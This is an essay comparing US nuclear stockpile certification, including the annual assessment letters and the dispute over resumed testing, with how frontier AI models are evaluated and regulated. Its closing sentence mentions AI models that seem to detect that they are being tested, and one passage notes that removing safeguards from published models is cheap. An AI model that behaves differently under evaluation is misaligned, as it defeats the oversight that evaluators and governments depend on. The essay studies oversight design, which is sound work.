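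Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to this and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training, when some of the worst risks may already exist. Their value will depend on whether they can publish what they find and on who can remove them.

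Review by a rival company would be harder to arrange. Los Alamos and Livermore compete for work and reputation, but the same government pays for both and owns their secrets. An AI company that gave a competitor its model's parameters would be giving away its main product. Most reviewers therefore come from organisations that have never built a frontier model, and they may not know where a developer's methods are usually weak.

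### Four letters to the president

To form its own view of the weapons, Strategic Command holds a meeting every June at which the laboratories, the Navy, the Air Force and NNSA brief a group of retired weapons experts. The group reports how confident it is in each type of weapon, whether any needs a nuclear test and where it disagrees with the laboratories. The commander relies largely on this report, adds what he knows about how the military would use the weapons, and says whether his confidence in each type has gone up or down.

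The current law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, gives the three directors and the commander until 1 December to submit their separate reports. Each has to answer more than a yes-or-no question about testing:

- If a nuclear test is necessary, they must say which one, and why nothing else would resolve the problem.
- They must also name any tests that would be useful but not necessary, and explain what the country would learn from them.
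- They must say whether the United States is ready to carry out these tests if the president orders them.
- They must report anything that made it harder for them to reach an accurate assessment.

By 1 February the secretaries of energy and defence must forward all four reports to the president. They may add comments and conclusions but may not change the reports. The president has until 15 March to send everything to Congress, and if he does not, the four officials must brief the congressional defence committees by 31 March. Officials told GAO that if a weapon needed a test, they would notify the president and Congress immediately rather than wait for these deadlines.

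None of the four can use a letter to take a weapon out of service or order a test. The law requires each of them to answer and forbids anyone from editing the answer. This protects a director who disagrees with the administration, because the president will read the disagreement in the director's own words and the defence committees in Congress will eventually hear of it.

The public will not see these submissions, because the law now requires them to be classified in full. Mason, then director of Los Alamos, wrote in *The state of the nuclear stockpile* (2021) that several of the directors' letters in the 1990s were unclassified and only a few pages long. The letters have since become much more detailed.

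### Schneider's charge

Mark Schneider argued in *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing* (National Institute for Public Policy, September 2025) that certification had become "a quasi-political exercise". Miller quotes this in his reply, along with Schneider's claim that vested interests have developed at the laboratories.

It is reasonable to suspect that a laboratory director would hesitate to ask for a nuclear test. The request would set off an international dispute and would amount to admitting that the programme that funds much of the laboratory's work had failed at its main task. The four officials who report each year have always said that no test is necessary. They would say this if the weapons were sound, but also if nobody dared to say otherwise, so their reports cannot show which is true. An AI audit that every model passes has the same problem.

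Miller answers that, in his experience, every step was extremely intense, with all the assumptions and uncertainties examined. He took part in the process himself, and outsiders can't check his account. GAO's report offers some independent support. It recorded that the directors did not always agree about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and that Strategic Command's experts drew attention to their disagreements with the laboratories. But most of those experts had retired from the laboratories, the armed services or large defence contractors, so they may have many of the same habits of thought.

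Recent events are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the laboratory directors and the commander tell the president what he wants to hear. In 2026, a few months after the president publicly ordered tests, they again found the weapons reliable without nuclear explosions. If they had wanted to please him, they would presumably have found a reason to test. But Schneider's point about vested interests still stands, because the laboratories may benefit from continuing stewardship whoever is president.

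The two men also disagree about money. Schneider claims that the National Ignition Facility's annual running cost would pay for enough tests to assure the stockpile. Miller puts that cost at about $400 million, and points out that the testing budget in 1985 was $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in today's money. That is half of NNSA's present budget for research, testing and engineering, so he thinks a return to testing would wreck the existing programme. Miller's comparison is a little unfair, since the 1985 budget paid for a full series of tests and Schneider suggests that a few would do. Miller replies that a few tests might just add to overconfidence, which he considers the laboratories' main risk.

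The one change Miller recommends is that the government order an extensive external review of the basis for confidence in the stockpile, with access to all the classified data. The last such study dates from 1999. A new review would address Schneider's charge more directly than a nuclear test could, because a successful explosion would provide little evidence about whether directors feel free to report bad news. It would be difficult to find reviewers who understand warheads and do not owe their careers to the laboratories.

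### A programme that may feed an arms race

Another objection to stewardship is that it produces too much knowledge about nuclear weapons. *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026) argues that the United States now learns more about nuclear explosions from stewardship than it did from explosive tests. The test-ban treaty was meant to slow the improvement of nuclear weapons by limiting such knowledge, so the programme, it argues, violates the spirit of the treaty.

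They point out that the programme's purpose has shifted. Its 1994 strategy stated that the laboratories were not designing new weapons. By 2018 the Pentagon's nuclear policy review had rejected a rigid rule against new nuclear capabilities, and under its plan for fiscal year 2025 the programme aims to define warheads for "anticipated future threats". They expect other countries to respond. Russia, France, Britain and China already have similar programmes, and China is building a laser fusion laboratory with an experimental bay about 50% larger than Livermore's.

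Prager and Córdova Carrizales compare three policies. The present policy of stewardship without tests contributes to an arms race. Testing with little or no stewardship would probably be worse, because other countries would have a strong incentive to test too. They favor having neither testing nor stewardship, or at least cutting stewardship back to what safety and security require. This would slightly reduce assurance that the weapons work, but they think the loss hardly matters, since no enemy would count on thousands of American warheads failing.

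Their evidence that stewardship drives the competition is thin. China might want a large laser for fusion energy, or to maintain its own weapons, whatever the United States did. They cite India's refusal to sign the treaty in 1996, but in the passage they quote, India's ambassador objects to other countries keeping nuclear weapons at all and doesn't mention simulation. They also write that the nuclear parts of American weapons have always produced their specified yield. That claim is hard to reconcile with JASON's rough count of 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, unless they mean only the designs that entered service.

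It is also unclear whether the policy Prager and Córdova Carrizales prefer would last. When President Clinton backed a complete test ban in 1995, he made a stewardship programme the first of six conditions, to reassure people who worried about the condition of the weapons. If the government dismantled the programme, the directors might lose confidence in some warhead and ask for a test, which would lead to the outcome the pair think is worse.

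In the yearly assessment of nuclear weapons, four officials report on whether each weapon works and whether it needs a test. They are not asked whether the knowledge they gather to answer those questions makes the country safer. AI evaluators have a similar blind spot, since tests that reveal new software flaws or better ways to elicit dangerous abilities also create knowledge that other people could use.

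### The directive of October 2025

It was unclear what President Trump meant when he announced at the end of October 2025 that he had ordered the Department of War, as his administration calls the Pentagon, to conduct nuclear tests. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time without exploding them. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up.

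In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead Strategic Command, told senators that he supported the latest finding that the arsenal was reliable and needed no warhead tests (Military Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, testified in the Senate that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Defense Daily, *State Department Arms Control Chief*).

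On 13 May 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the directors and the commander had again certified the stockpile on the basis of non-explosive tests, and that "our arsenal is ready to go", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. But he added that the president might have "other reasons" to want a nuclear test. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, told the same hearing that his agency carries out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. He agreed with Wright on the technical question and said that the geopolitical and political questions were for the president.

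Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, has since cited suspected secret Chinese tests as one such reason. He told a Strategic Command conference that they justified American preparations to resume nuclear explosions, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

The underground chemical blast that NNSA announced in September 2026 was related to the same suspicion. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. NNSA imitated this with a chemical explosion in a cavity about 300 metres down. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, notes that China is alleged to be conducting muffled nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* observed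 after the blast that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions. As of December 2026, Washington had not announced any such explosion.

The dispute is therefore now mainly about whether a test would deter China or encourage it and others to test more, rather than whether stewardship works. The officials responsible for the weapons say stewardship works, and an argument based on Chinese behaviour doesn't require them to be wrong. The yearly assessment doesn't cover how other countries would respond to a test. If Miller is right that the data become less valuable as the yield falls, the laboratories also wouldn't learn much from matching small secret tests with similar ones.

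### Government powers over frontier models

For AI, the American government's closest equivalent to the yearly assessment is Executive Order 14409. It directs several departments to develop classified benchmarks for what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. A model that meets the classified standard becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary.

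The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, helps to write the benchmarks and alone decides which models meet them. A policy proposal that the Federation of American Scientists published with its announcement objects to giving the director both roles. If the agency sets the threshold too low, it will delay harmless models, and if it sets it too high, dangerous ones will be released without safeguards. Nobody outside the government can catch either mistake. Developers can't see what the tests measure or check that the agency treats competitors alike, so they may choose not to take part.

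The weapons programme separates these roles. The Air Force and Navy specify what a warhead must do and the conditions it must survive, and the laboratories assess whether it does. The proposal would bring AI assessment closer to this arrangement by having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, test the models. They would report that a model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined, and the NSA director would still make the final decision. The proposal puts the cost at $30–75 million in the first year.

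Such centres have an advantage over most private evaluators because they do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the agencies that sponsor them. The three weapons laboratories are also federally funded research centres, and Schneider complains that such institutions come to share their sponsors' interests.

Other arrangements rely more on auditors. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six large technology companies had signed a White House accord to adopt internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and its auditors would work for the companies they examine. Illinois is due to introduce audits of AI developers in 2028.

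The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

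| Arrangement | Who sees the data | Who can refuse | What is binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly weapons assessment | Laboratories, military, president and Congress | The president decides after reading the four reports | The duty to report, and to forward the reports unchanged |
| System card or safety case | The developer, and the public as far as it publishes | The developer | Mostly the developer's own policy |
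| Outside or embedded evaluator | The evaluator, as far as the developer allows | The evaluator can withhold its opinion but not stop a release | Whatever the two have agreed |
| White House accord | The company's auditor | The company | Nothing in law |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government agencies | The NSA director can designate a model but not forbid it | Nothing; developers volunteer |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, on request | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The Act's duties, backed by fines |

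Even the European Commission's powers mostly take effect after a model has reached the market. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so it works more like a regulator that recalls defective cars than one that licenses nuclear reactors. If a developer has published a model for download, a recall can stop the developer from distributing it but cannot retrieve the copies other people have downloaded.

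### State laboratories and competing companies

The nuclear weapons assessment was designed for a small, closed set of weapons that changed slowly. In 2007, GAO counted nine types, all designed during the Cold War, and each assessment cycle took about 14 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A 14-month assessment of the first model would have ended in November 2027, when few customers would probably still be using it. AI assessors must either work much faster and accept more uncertainty, or persuade developers to release models less often.

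There are also many more AI developers than nuclear weapons laboratories. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, cite a count in which companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They accept that both nuclear technology and AI could cause catastrophes, have peaceful uses, and depend on scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for weapons, advanced chips for AI), but they think the differences matter more. Inspectors can look for the steps that making a bomb requires and a power station does not. No such steps separate a model that helps design medicines from one that helps make a nerve agent. Anyone can copy a published model, and removing its safeguards is cheap.

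Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments cannot contain AI and should therefore concentrate on how people use it. One of their examples is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous manoeuvres by their navies without limiting the ships. They also want companies to assess risks rigorously in secure facilities before releasing advanced models. They base this recommendation on how scientists handle dangerous research on viruses, but it is also close to what the weapons laboratories do.

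Hatz agrees that the differences are large and that copying nuclear institutions would seldom work. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, because many writers she reviewed use it for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be very similar. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rival AI powers might behave. Others look for mistakes to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead, so a plan for AI that locks in one country's advantage will probably fail too. Others use the same history to show that governments have seriously considered radical proposals before.

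Her argument is convincing for borrowing ideas and warnings, but less so for borrowing a procedure. She quotes earlier authors' warning that there is only one nuclear history, and nobody can rerun it to see which policies made the difference. She also writes little about assessing weapons without testing them. The works she reviews on domestic safety draw mostly on nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, where regulators can learn from a long record of ordinary operation and accidents.

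A part of the weapons assessment therefore suits AI only if the conditions that make it work also hold for AI. Review by a rival laboratory works because one government owns both laboratories and their data. Random inspection works because the military knows where every warhead is. Neither condition holds for AI companies in general. The rules that reports must reach the president unaltered and must state whatever made an accurate assessment difficult don't depend on anything about warheads, and a government could apply them now to evaluators' reports on AI models. AI evaluators would have many such difficulties to report, including too little time, restricted access and models that seem to detect that they are being tested.
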